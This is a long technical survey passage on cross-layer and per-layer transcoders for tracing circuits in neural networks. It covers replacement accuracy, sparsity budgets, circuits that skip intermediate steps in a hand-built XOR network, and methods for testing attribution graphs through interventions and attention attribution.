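The two methods performed almost equally well on images. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained both on CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing it with written labels. CLIP's transformer has a token for each patch of the picture and one summary token, which CLIP uses to classify the picture. The table shows the percentage of pictures CLIP classified correctly when transcoders replaced the MLPs in all 12 layers, with 128 features active per token and layer.

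| Test set | Original model | PLTs, all tokens | CLT, all tokens | PLTs, summary token only | CLT, summary token only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65 | 53.89 | 51.12 | 61.40 | 61.74 |
| COCO | 43.12 | 39.54 | 39.12 | 43.22 | 43.36 |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42 | 70.10 | 68.90 | 80.46 | 80.86 |

PLTs did slightly better than the CLT when the replacement covered all tokens, but slightly worse when it covered only the summary token. The contributions of different layers may explain this. At the patches, each layer's features accounted for most of their own MLP's output, so the CLT behaved much like a set of PLTs. It drew heavily on features from many earlier layers only at the summary token.

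Classification accuracy doesn't measure how long or how complete a graph is, so a CLT could still give better graphs for the same model. But the result shows that cross-layer decoders don't always make a more accurate replacement.

Chatzoudis and colleagues also replaced only the last MLP and kept, for each picture, just the four source layers that contributed most. On ImageNet-100, accuracy was 80.56%, compared with 80.54% with all 12. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 61.31% to 59.96%. Many of the connections into the last layer therefore matter little for a given picture. The top four can differ between pictures, so this doesn't mean one could delete the same eight every time.

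*Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (2026) applies CLTs to ESM2, a model of protein sequences. The CLTs recovered 82% to 89% of the model's performance on classifying protein families and predicting function. Circuits with under 1% of the features kept up to 79% of the model's accuracy. These figures compare the CLTs with the original model, so they don't show whether PLTs would have done worse.

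### One budget for all the layers

A CLT also needs a rule for how many features may be active at each layer. With ordinary TopK, every layer gets the same number, although some MLPs are much harder to predict than others. A sparsity penalty lets the number vary by layer, but controls the total only indirectly.

In Cross-Layer TopK, Zhuo and colleagues fix the total for each token and let the layers compete for it. Each feature gets the score

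$$s_i = z_i\, \lVert D_i \rVert$$

which is its activation multiplied by the joint length of its decoder directions. This measures how much the feature writes over all the layers it reaches. The CLT ranks the features of all layers together and keeps those with the highest scores. For Qwen3 8B, they kept 360 features per token, an average of ten per layer. Their CLT has 32,768 features at each layer and about 94 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as Qwen3 8B itself. They trained it on 3.2 billion tokens.

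They compared it with three other CLTs. Despite its name, the Per-Layer TopK baseline is a CLT that keeps exactly ten features at each layer, so the study includes no PLTs. BatchTopK applies a single limit on active features across all layers and tokens in a training batch. The circuit scores are averages over 100 prompts.

| CLT | Features active per token | FVU | Features that had stopped activating | Replacement score | Completeness score |
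|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | – | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Cross-Layer TopK had the best result on every measure of reconstruction and circuits. The fairest comparison is with Per-Layer TopK, which has the same number of active features and the same training settings. Cross-Layer TopK's reconstruction was only slightly better, but its replacement score was 0.04 higher.

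BatchTopK did slightly better during training, with an FVU of 26.98%. But after training it can't rank features across a batch, so it needs a fixed threshold for each feature. These thresholds were too high, especially for rare features, so fewer features were active than intended.

The JumpReLU result may reflect tuning more than the method. Two-fifths of its features had stopped activating, and it never reached the target of 360. Lindsey and colleagues, who used a different penalty and tuned carefully, found JumpReLU the best choice for CLTs on GPT-2. Even here, JumpReLU had the second-highest replacement score despite the worst reconstruction. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which give influence more paths through the graph.

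### Which layers get the features

With ten features at every layer, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was about 5% to 12% in the first few layers, rose above 40% in layers 15 to 19, and fell below 4% in the last layer. Cross-Layer TopK used more features in the difficult layers. Most of layers 10 to 22 received 12 to 14 features per token, with a peak of 14.36 at layer 16, while the last layer received 0.90. From layer 5 to layer 27, the number of features had a correlation of 0.85 with the difficulty of the layer.

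This reallocation improved reconstruction in the first 27 layers and worsened it in the last nine. The largest gain was 2.0 percentage points, at layer 1, and the largest loss was 2.2, at layer 35. In the difficult layers 15 to 19, FVU fell by 1.3 to 1.6 points.

Early layers received more features than their difficulty would suggest, such as 13.8 at layer 3. The scoring rule helps explain this, because it favors features that can write to more layers. Suppose two features are equally active and each has a direction of length 0.5 at every layer it can write to. The one at layer 3 can write to 34 layers, so its joint length is $0.5\sqrt{34}$, or about 2.9, compared with about 0.7 for the one at layer 35, which can write to two. The early feature's score is therefore about four times as high.

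The number of active features at a layer is therefore a poor measure of how much the model computes there. If Qwen formed a concept in its last few layers, the CLT would have few features available to represent it there, and might attribute it to features from earlier layers. The pattern also varies between CLTs. In the joint review, Lindsey and colleagues describe CLTs at Google DeepMind in which the number of active features generally rose with depth before dropping sharply in the last few layers.

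### Faster training and its limits

Fixing the number of active features also makes training faster, because it sets in advance how many decoder directions the software will need. On 128 GPUs, Zhuo and colleagues cut the time for one step from 1.025 to 0.355 seconds, a 2.9-fold speedup. Dividing the decoder differently among the GPUs gave a 1.9-fold speedup by itself, and skipping inactive features provided the rest. At these speeds, training on 3.2 billion tokens would take about 39 hours instead of 111. Per-Layer TopK also fixes the number of active features, so it should benefit similarly.

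FVU falls slowly as the dictionary grows. It fell in proportion to $m^{-0.16}$, where $m$ is the number of features per layer, and to $k^{-0.13}$, where $k$ is the average number active per layer. Doubling the features lowered FVU by about 11%, and doubling the number active lowered it by about 9%. If the trend in $m$ continued well beyond the sizes tested, halving FVU would take about 76 times as many features. Zhuo and colleagues report that cost already kept them from training a larger CLT.

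### What Google released

*Gemma Scope 2*, the work of a well-equipped laboratory, provides CLTs for only the two smallest of its five Gemma 3 model sizes. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs and PLTs for every layer at all five sizes, which have 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. The SAEs cover the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, and the PLTs come with and without skip connections. All five sizes also have the four-layer crosscoders. Every dictionary has one version for the base model and another for the chat model.

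On one prompt, an invented acronym that the 1B chat model had to complete, the CLT needed fewer features than the PLTs to account for any given share of the influence on the output. Skip connections made the graphs more compact for both methods. These results are more favorable than the one on GPT-2, but they come from a single prompt and a different measure.

The CLTs most likely stop at the 1B model because larger models would require too much compute and memory. Skipping inactive features kept compute roughly proportional to the number of layers, but the number of parameters still grew with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues had to split the decoder weights over many devices. The 27B model has 62 layers, compared with 26 in the 1B model, and its residual stream is almost five times as wide. With the same number of features per layer, its CLT would need about 26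 times as many decoder parameters.

The CLTs for Qwen3 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku show that CLTs can be trained for larger models by groups willing to pay for the training. But a researcher who wants to trace a circuit through every layer of Gemma 3 27B with this public collection has to use PLTs.

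## Can a cross-layer transcoder skip a step the model takes?

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can skip a step in at least one small network, whose steps are all known because researchers set its weights by hand. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a CLT that reproduces everything the network computes but leaves out the second of its two steps. The evidence that CLTs do the same in language models is weaker.

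### A network with two known steps

The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is +1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. There is no attention, only two MLPs that add their outputs to a residual stream. The first MLP, layer 0, has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If a is +1 and b is −1, then e is 1. If they are the other way around, f is 1, and if they are equal, both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. Layer 1 has a single neuron, which is 1 only if both XORs are true:

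$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

Take the input a = 1, b = −1, c = −1, d = 1. At layer 0, e and h are both 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, while f and g are 0. At layer 1, i is 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 1. If someone erased e from the stream before layer 1 read it, i would be 0.

Lange and colleagues trained a JumpReLU CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure toward sparsity, it reconstructed the outputs of both MLPs perfectly without activating any layer-1 features. Eight layer-0 features reconstructed both outputs, using their second set of decoder directions to write to layer 1's output.

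A simplified version shows how this is possible. Suppose a layer-0 feature computes a − b − c + d with a threshold of 3. On the input above, the total is 4. Changing any one of the four values lowers it to 2, so the feature is active only on this input. If it writes a quarter of a unit of each of e, h and i for each unit of activation, it reproduces all three values at once. Twelve of the 16 inputs activate at least one neuron, so twelve such features would reproduce the whole network, with at most one active on any input.

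The CLT that Lange and colleagues trained is a more compact lookup table. Four of its features correspond to the four inputs that make the whole expression true. The other four detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel the outputs that should be absent.

In an attribution graph made from this CLT, i depends directly on a, b, c and d, and has no incoming edge from e or h. The graph wrongly predicts that erasing e between the layers would leave i at 1.

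Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) trained on the same network also reconstructed it perfectly, but they kept the second step. The layer-1 PLT read only e, f, g and h, and was active only when both XORs were true. It could also have skipped the step, because a, b, c and d were still in the stream, and four features that each detected one of the true combinations would have been just as sparse. But it could not use features from layer 0, and a single feature that reads e + f + g + h is simpler.

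Ameisen and colleagues had warned that even a CLT with zero reconstruction error might lack mechanistic faithfulness, their term for using the model's own mechanisms. They hoped that training on varied text and making the CLT match the activations of every layer, instead of only the final output, would limit the problem. The XOR result weakens the hope that matching every layer helps. This CLT matched every layer exactly, but a CLT feature can supply a layer's output without reading that layer's input.

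### Why training favors the shortcut

On the example input, a step-by-step description needs three active features, for e, h and i, while the lookup table in the simplified version needs one. Any CLT must also have at least one feature active at layer 0 to rebuild that layer's output. Having that feature write to layer 1 as well adds little penalty, whereas a separate layer-1 feature would increase the number of active features.

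How little it costs depends on the penalty. A feature with a direction of length 1 at each of 16 layers has a joint norm of 4 and a summed norm of 16, and the tanh in Ameisen and colleagues' loss makes the extra layers cheaper still. The table shows the penalty, as a multiple of $\lambda$, for a feature whose activation times the constant $c$ is 0.5:

| Penalty | Writes to one layer | Writes to 16 layers |
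|---|---|---|
| Joint norm, without tanh | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Summed norm, without tanh | 0.50 | 8.00 |
| Joint norm inside tanh | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Summed norm inside tanh | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Separate tanh for each layer, then summed | 0.46 | 7.39 |

Because the joint norm is inside the tanh, a feature that writes to 16 layers instead of one gets roughly double the penalty, while 16 separate one-layer features would get 16 times the penalty. For a feature four times as active, writing to 16 layers instead of one raises the penalty only from 0.96 to 1.00.

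Other training methods can let a feature write to extra layers with no added sparsity penalty. McDougall and colleagues penalize the number of active features, regardless of the lengths of their decoder vectors. Ordinary TopK doesn't depend on those lengths either.

Shallow shortcuts usually need a larger dictionary. With two pairs of inputs, a lookup table needs four features for the cases where the whole expression is true, and the network itself has five neurons. With 15 pairs, the table would need 32,768 features and the network 31 neurons. Zhuo and colleagues have 32,768 features at each layer of their CLT for Qwen3 8B. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that lookup tables may be infeasible for larger problems, which would force a CLT to learn the intermediate steps.

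Natural text is less demanding than this calculation suggests because most combinations of concepts rarely occur. A CLT could use a lookup table for the common combinations and still have a low average error.

### Concentration in the early layers

If CLTs take shortcuts in language models, features that read early layers should contribute disproportionately to the CLT's output. Lange and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small by training a CLT and a set of PLTs on 100 million tokens, with 10,000 features per layer and an average of about 12 to 15 active. Layer 0 of the CLT had more active features than later layers, often over three times as many, while the PLTs had a similar number at every layer. They trained the PLTs jointly, with one loss summed over all layers, so the difference does not come from training each layer separately.

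The result fits the theory, but a CLT that skipped no steps would also show some of this pattern. When several MLPs strengthen the same concept, a CLT needs a feature only at the first of those layers, so its later layers have fewer active features.

The pattern also differs between models. Zhuo and colleagues' CLT for Qwen3 8B had the most active features at layer 16 of 36. Their JumpReLU CLT also peaked at layer 16, and its layers had between 1.35 and 28.49 active features. A peak in the middle doesn't rule out skipping, because a feature at layer 16 can skip steps at layers 17 to 35.

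The second test used attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B. For each prompt, Lange and colleagues added up the positive edges from features to the top output token and calculated what share came from features at or below each layer. With PLTs, the share grew roughly in proportion to depth. With a CLT, nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1. (They give the number of prompts as 60 in the text and 45 in the figure caption. The prompts included memorized passages, prompts they wrote themselves and ordinary sentences from the internet.)

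This difference is striking, but the measure exaggerates it. If a CLT feature reads layer 1, the measure assigns everything the feature writes, up to the last layer, to layer 1. Splitting each edge by the layer where the feature writes would show how much of the contribution enters the stream early. Counting only positive edges can also inflate the share. If one early feature adds 50 to the output and another subtracts 49, the measure counts 50 instead of the net 1. The comparison is also less controlled than the one on GPT-2, since the CLT and the PLTs came from different research groups.

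### What attention prevents

The XOR network has no attention, but in a real model attention limits how much a CLT can skip, because each CLT feature reads a single token position. In the early layers, attention has moved little or no information about Dallas to the final "in" of the Dallas prompt, so an early feature there can't look up "Austin".

At the word "Dallas", however, the step from Dallas to Texas could disappear from the graph. An early "Dallas" feature could write the "Texas" direction at all the later layers, and attention would carry that signal to the word "in". The graph would then show a direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin". A reader would take this for the shortcut that bypasses Texas, even if the model had worked out the state first.

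CLTs sometimes keep this step, and the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows both the two-step route and an apparent shortcut. But we can't tell from the graph how much of the shortcut is real, because the CLT may have produced some of it by skipping the middle step of the two-step route.

### The MIT license

The MIT license, which accompanies much open-source software, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 2B has memorized it and predicts "sell" with a probability of nearly 100%. Lange and colleagues traced this prediction with PLTs and with a CLT, and got a different explanation from each.

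In the PLT graph, two groups of late features combine at the word "or". One promotes any form of "sell", including "sold" and "selling". The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. It gets input from the verbs earlier in the list and from features for software and legal text. Some tokens specific to the license also connect directly to the "sell" group, and these connections may be the memorized part. On this account, the model uses general grammar and adds a small correction from memory.

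The CLT graph also has a feature for saying "sell" and one that is active at exactly the commas in this list. Their inputs come mainly from features at layers 0 and 1, which identify individual tokens or are active on everything. The graph has no counterpart to the present-tense group. It suggests that the model simply memorized the passage.

Lange and colleagues then tested the present-tense features on other text. A language model wrote 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 controls. The features were active where expected in 11 of the 20 prompts, and in none of the controls. Steering the model modestly against the features changed its prediction on the license from "sell" to "selling". On a made-up license, the same intervention produced words such as "publishing" and "printing".

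So the features represent something general that can affect the original model's output. If they had been active only on the MIT license, a CLT could reasonably have merged them into a feature for that license.

I think the steering result is weaker evidence about memorization than it first appears. The two steered features are at layers 22 and 25 of 26, close to the output, and they promote present-tense verbs. Steering against them should make "sell" less likely however the model arrives at the word. The experiment shows what these directions do, but not that the model normally predicts "sell" from the tense of the other verbs.

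Lange and colleagues accept that the CLT may be right here, and that the PLTs may show an intermediate step that the model doesn't take because it is really doing a shallow lookup. This particular CLT may also have failed to learn one feature, as any dictionary can. Lange and colleagues argue that the sparsity penalty makes such failures systematic, though a single case can't establish that.

### Does a skipped step matter if the answer is right?

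Some readers of the XOR result objected that a one-layer description is not wrong, because one MLP could compute the whole expression. Lange replied that the real circuit has two steps, and that a CLT is meant to show how the original model solves the task.

A more practical version of the objection is that a skipped step matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The simplified lookup feature does make such wrong predictions. If a is 0.5 instead of 1 and the other inputs stay the same, the real network gives e = 0.5, h = 1 and i = 0.5. The feature's total is 3.5, which is still above its threshold, so it writes 0.875 for all three. PLTs whose features matched the neurons would get every value right.

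Lange called testing on new inputs an interesting idea but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement. Two programs could multiply numbers by different methods, such as repeated addition and the method taught in school, and still agree on every input.

The two programs would still respond differently if someone changed their intermediate results. Likewise, the XOR network and the CLT produce the same outputs for all 16 inputs, but erasing e reveals a difference between them. A graph that omits a concept is a poor guide for someone who wants to change a model's behavior by suppressing that concept, however well the graph predicts outputs.

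### Per-layer transcoders can fail too

Per-layer transcoders can't serve as the standard for judging cross-layer transcoders, because a transcoder for a single layer can learn a mechanism that the layer doesn't use. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025), a short, preliminary note by Chris Olah of Anthropic, gives an example.

The model in this example computes the absolute value of each input separately, using two neurons for each:

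$$y_k = \text{ReLU}(x_k) + \text{ReLU}(-x_k)$$

On random data, where each input is either 0 or a number between −1 and 1, the transcoder learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then changed the data so that 5% of the time it was the same example, with the first three inputs at 1 and the rest at 0. The transcoder learned a feature for that example that detected the three inputs together and wrote all three outputs. The features that normally handle those inputs shifted so that they were no longer active on that example.

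The incentive is the same as in the XOR network, since the transcoder can describe the repeated example with one special feature instead of three ordinary ones. In Olah's experiments, how much the transcoder memorized depended on how often the example was repeated multiplied by how strongly training rewarded sparsity. The MIT license appears many times on the internet, so a transcoder trained on web text might memorize it even if the model relied on general rules.

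One has to change the input slightly to see that the special feature is wrong. Suppose it computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ and writes the result to all three outputs. On the repeated example it correctly gives 1, 1, 1. If the first input drops to 0.8, the real outputs are 0.8, 1, 1, but the feature gives 0.8, 0.8, 0.8.

The Jacobian of a layer is the matrix that records how much each output changes with each input. For the three inputs in the repeated example, the real and invented versions are:

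$$J_{\text{real}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{invented}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Olah added a penalty for the difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the model's. Computing both matrices in full would take a lot of computation, so the penalty compares their effects on random vectors. The penalty removed the special feature, although the ordinary features for the three inputs remained slightly distorted.

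Matching the Jacobian perfectly may not be desirable in a real model. If a concept is spread over ten neurons that also help represent other concepts, activating it makes the layer slightly sensitive to those concepts too. The Jacobian includes these side effects of superposition, which a good explanation should probably leave out. A transcoder could also satisfy the Jacobian penalty by learning features that are barely active but change steeply.

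Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how well the Jacobians of transcoders match those of real MLPs, using public PLTs for Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. In late layers, the PLTs scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower on cosine similarity than a sparse selection of the MLP's own neurons. Nearly all the agreement came from transcoder features that closely resemble single neurons. The other features accounted for only about 0.1, except in the last few layers. The features least like neurons, which researchers might hope represent the model's real concepts, therefore explain little of how an MLP responds to small changes in its input.

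The sparsity of both kinds of transcoder may also hide simple rules that the model uses. In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues discuss evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometric operations, but attribution graphs for addition contain lookup features for particular combinations of numbers. These features can give the right answer on every prompt without showing the structure the prompts share.

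### Testing the handoff between layers

Lange and colleagues propose an inter-layer ablation to test whether a CLT has skipped a step. The ablation hides the first layer's output from the second layer but leaves it in the residual stream. Removing the first layer's neuron altogether would be less informative, because the neuron's output could matter even if the second layer doesn't read it.

The table applies this to the XOR network and to the two earlier cases where layers 10 and 11 each write 3 units of "Texas".

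| | Normal result | Result with the handoff blocked | Directions the two layers write |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR network | i = 1 | i = 0 | At right angles |
| Amplification of "Texas" | 6 | 3 | The same |
| Joint computation of "Texas" | 6 | 6 | The same |

Only in joint computation does the result survive intact, and there a CLT is right to use a single feature.

Lange and colleagues use direction to distinguish amplification from a real intermediate step. If the two layers write at right angles to each other, they consider that unambiguous evidence of a separate step. That seems too strong for language models, where MLPs appear to copy many features into a new direction essentially unchanged. An experimenter should also check whether the two features are active on the same tokens. In the XOR network they are not, because e can be 1 when i is 0.

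The experimenter also has to know which direction to hide, and the CLT may have no feature for it, so candidate directions would have to come from PLTs, SAEs or a comparison of prompts. An easier warning sign to check is a layer where the model's neurons are clearly active but the CLT has no active features, as at layer 1 of the XOR network.

### Changing the training

Lange and colleagues suggest several remedies and consider a summed norm the most promising, because it removes the sparsity penalty's bias toward features that span many layers. Jakob Hansen tried this while training CLTs for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers. The lengths of the decoder directions varied more, which made it harder to choose the constant inside tanh.

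The change probably did so little because tanh has already leveled off at 16 layers. In the penalty table, switching from the joint to the summed norm inside tanh raises the penalty for 16 layers only from 0.96 to 1.00. Applying tanh to each layer separately and adding the results would raise it to 7.39, but this would penalize one feature at 16 layers as much as 16 features, removing the incentive to merge features that really do span layers. Hansen's informal trial is also only indirect evidence about skipped steps, since it measured where features were active and not whether the CLT's circuits were correct.

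Another remedy is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. In a model with 80 layers, a limit of five layers would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 390. The limit would prevent the longest jumps, and CLTs would take much less compute to train. It would not have helped with the XOR network, where the skipped step is in the next layer.

Lange and colleagues also consider penalizing an uneven distribution of active features across layers, which could force the CLT to learn spurious features for layers that do little. Finally, they suggest rewarding features whose activations follow those of real neurons.

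Olah's Jacobian penalty might also work for CLTs, although Olah tested it only on a transcoder for one layer. When both XORs are true, layer 1's output changes if e changes. The CLT has no active features that read layer 1, so its prediction of that output doesn't respond to a change made between the layers. Penalizing this mismatch would push the CLT to learn the missing feature, even though its reconstruction is already perfect.

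## How can a traced circuit be tested, and what can it not show?

An attribution graph predicts how later features and the output will change if an experimenter suppresses or amplifies a feature. The standard test is to suppress or amplify that feature in the original model and compare the result with the prediction.

### The intervention test

Ameisen and colleagues tried this on the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their 18-layer model completes with "DAG". In the graph, features for each word lead to features for saying its first letter, and these lead to the "say DAG" features. The researchers set every feature in a group to the negative of its normal activation and measured the effect on the other groups. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "say DA_" features.

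Interventions can also show that two routes are separate. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has one route to the answer "basketball" from the name and another from the words "plays" and "sport". Suppressing either the "Michael Jordan" group or the "sport" group had a large effect on the answer but a much smaller effect on the other group.

When an experiment suppresses a feature in a traced circuit, part of the result is almost guaranteed. Suppose feature A excites B, B excites C, and C raises the probability of "DAG". The edge from A to B is a fixed linear effect given the model's attention weights, and the experiment freezes those weights too, so suppressing A will almost always weaken B. Whether C and the output also change is more informative, because that depends on how the original model's MLPs respond.

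The features in a traced circuit also belong to the transcoder, so a researcher can mistake the transcoder's mechanism for the model's. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses this limit using the Dallas graph. Measuring the features' effect on the original model's output makes the mistake less likely but does not rule it out.

### Steering a feature that writes to many layers

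A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature writes to many layers, so changing its output at a single layer tests only part of an edge. Changing its output at each layer while the model runs can count the same effect twice.

Suppose a "Texas" feature writes 2 units at layer 10 and 2 at layer 11, and layer 11 of the original model writes its 2 units only in response to layer 10's. Removing the feature should leave nothing:

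| | Layer 10 writes | Layer 11 writes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Subtract the feature at each layer as the model runs | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Calculate both changed outputs first, then hold them fixed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, layer 11 has already stopped writing "Texas" when the experimenter subtracts another 2 units. The third row shows constrained patching, the method Ameisen and colleagues used. They hold the changed outputs fixed over a chosen range of layers and let the MLPs in later layers respond freely.

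It is hard to choose where the range should end. In the acronym example, the "Analytics" features act mostly through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG" features at layer 13 and beyond. If the range ends too early, it leaves out some of what the "Analytics" features write. If it extends past layer 13, it starts to fix the outputs that are supposed to change, and if it covers every layer, it fixes all of them and the experiment tests nothing.

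Iterative patching instead recalculates the transcoder features at each layer in the range. This captures the knock-on effects, but only as the replacement model computes them, and errors build up with each round of encoding and decoding.

In the case studies, the researchers usually tried several end layers and used the one with the largest effect, which biases the results in the graph's favor. If ten end layers gave independent random effects with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the largest would still average about 1.5. Results at neighboring layers are surely correlated, so the real bias is probably smaller.

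They also chose the steering strength partly by what worked. Reversing "say _A" at its normal strength had only a minor effect on the answer, but reversing it at five times that strength had a clear effect. The "say _A" group contains one feature, while "say D_" contains six, so the weak result could mean the group is incomplete. A stricter test would fix the layer and strength in advance, or run the same search over layers and strengths with random features.

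### How well the predictions hold

A more systematic test used a fixed range of layers. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graph, one at a time, and measured how much each later feature changed. These changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the graph's influence scores. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so a value of 1 would mean that pairs with more predicted influence always had larger effects.

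A correlation of 0.72 is good evidence that the graphs identify which features matter to which others. It is weaker evidence about details, because both influence and effect are absolute values, so a graph with excitation and suppression swapped throughout could get the same score. The near-guaranteed direct effects probably also raise the correlation.

A harder test compares everything that changes. The researchers disturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way at one token, then subtracted the undisturbed activations from each. Let $\Delta$ be the resulting change in the original model and $\hat\Delta$ the change in the replacement. One layer later, the results were roughly

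$$\cos(\Delta, \hat\Delta) \approx 0.8, \qquad \frac{\lVert \Delta - \hat\Delta \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta \rVert^2} \approx 0.4$$

The second formula assumes the usual normalization of the error. A cosine of 0.8 means the two changes point about 37 degrees apart. Even if $\hat\Delta$ had the best possible length, the error would be $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, so nearly all the error at this stage comes from the direction.

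Over later layers, the predicted direction of the change gradually becomes less accurate, but its predicted size can become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. The researchers suspect this happens because the local replacement model freezes normalization, which would otherwise rescale the disturbed vector. A graph's predictions are therefore more reliable for the next few layers than for an output many layers away.

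The case studies were more successful than one might expect from these figures, but they used an easier test. They typically changed several features at once and checked whether the effects went in the expected direction.

### Controls and benchmarks

A useful control is to compare the effect of removing a circuit's features with the effect of removing random ones. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, which used per-layer transcoders to study how Alibaba's Qwen3 models manage a store of facts from past conversations. They traced circuits on one set of examples, then removed each circuit's top ten features on held-out examples. The random features they removed for comparison were other active features from the same layers and token position.

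In the model with 0.6 billion parameters, removing the circuit for deciding whether to add, update or delete a fact changed the probability of the model's chosen token by 0.259 more than removing random features did. For the circuit that extracts facts from a conversation, the difference was 0.004, and its confidence interval included zero. The same procedure had traced both circuits, so without the comparison with random features, the second might have looked as real as the first.

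A null result can also mean that the computation is spread over many features. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the difference for the fact-extraction circuit rose from 0.224 with ten features removed to 0.358 with 100.

Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, found the same problem with CLTs. Changing a single feature often had no effect at all, because other features carried the same information or compensated. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma 2 2B and 255 in Llama 3.2 1B had any effect individually. To find features that matter in combination, the researchers calculated

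$$\text{Syn}(i,j) = M(\{i,j\}) - M(\{i\}) - M(\{j\})$$

where $M$ measures how much of the model's behavior the given features recover. A negative value suggests that the two are redundant. In Llama, a feature for tokens beginning with J scored about −0.375 with a feature for "Jacob", but +0.156 with one for given names. Testing the J feature alone could therefore give a misleading idea of its importance.

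They also measured how much of a model's performance a small circuit preserves. The task was indirect object identification, in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". With up to 200 features per prompt, circuits recovered an average of 43% of the performance in Llama and 55% in Gemma. With 50 features, the best method recovered 30% in Llama and 34% in Gemma.

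Circuit benchmarks often call this measure faithfulness, but it is a weaker standard than mechanistic faithfulness because it depends only on outputs. It can also rank the wrong circuit higher. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of the same size found by the same automatic method. In one group, faithfulness misranked 24.4% of pairs when the test replaced the excluded parts with activations from other inputs, and 46.2% when it replaced them with averages. In another group, choosing the more faithful circuit from a misranked pair lowered held-out performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

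*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that average faithfulness can also hide failures on individual inputs. The methods in these comparisons select connections between a model's own components, so the error rates may differ for transcoder graphs.

### Frozen attention

Interventions can test only what a graph includes, and a standard attribution graph leaves out why the model attends to particular tokens. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In Ameisen and colleagues' graph, "Sally" features at the first mention of the name lead directly to the answer. This is correct but unhelpful, because it doesn't explain why the model attended to that earlier word.

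The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, where option B is 1945. The graph traces the answer "B" back to features at option B but doesn't show how the model identified that option as correct. An intervention that also freezes attention can't show this either.

CLTs don't help, because they replace only the MLPs. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part. An attention head gives each pair of tokens a score before converting the scores into weights. For a token $q$ that is looking for information and an earlier token $k$ that might provide it, the score is

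$$s_{qk} = x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k$$

where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual streams at the two tokens and $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix. If an SAE splits each stream into features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features, plus terms for the constants and errors:

$$s_{qk} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j\, \big(v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j\big) + \dots$$

Here $a_i$ and $v_i$ are the activation and direction of a feature at $q$, and $a_j$ and $v_j$ are those of a feature at $k$. If two features have activations of 2 and 3, and the fixed weight between them is 0.5, they add 3 to the score. The method also calculates how much each head contributed to each edge.

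This calculation is difficult with transcoders because the number of possible paths through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues instead used an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so each edge crosses only one layer. They had tried two alternatives that model the attention outputs, but these accumulated more error. The drawback of using SAEs on the residual stream is that edges through the MLPs are no longer linear and may be specific to one prompt.

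In the "Aunt Sally" example, some heads attended to names in general, and more specifically to the names of aunts or uncles. The researchers suppressed the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the attention scores of 3% to 10% of the heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common aunts' names instead. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many heads to get the same result, which suggests that other heads normally compensate for the suppression.

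For the multiple-choice question, the important heads attended to "correct answer" features. Kamath and colleagues tested this mechanism by suppressing the features at option B and adding them to A or C. They report that the experiments supported it.

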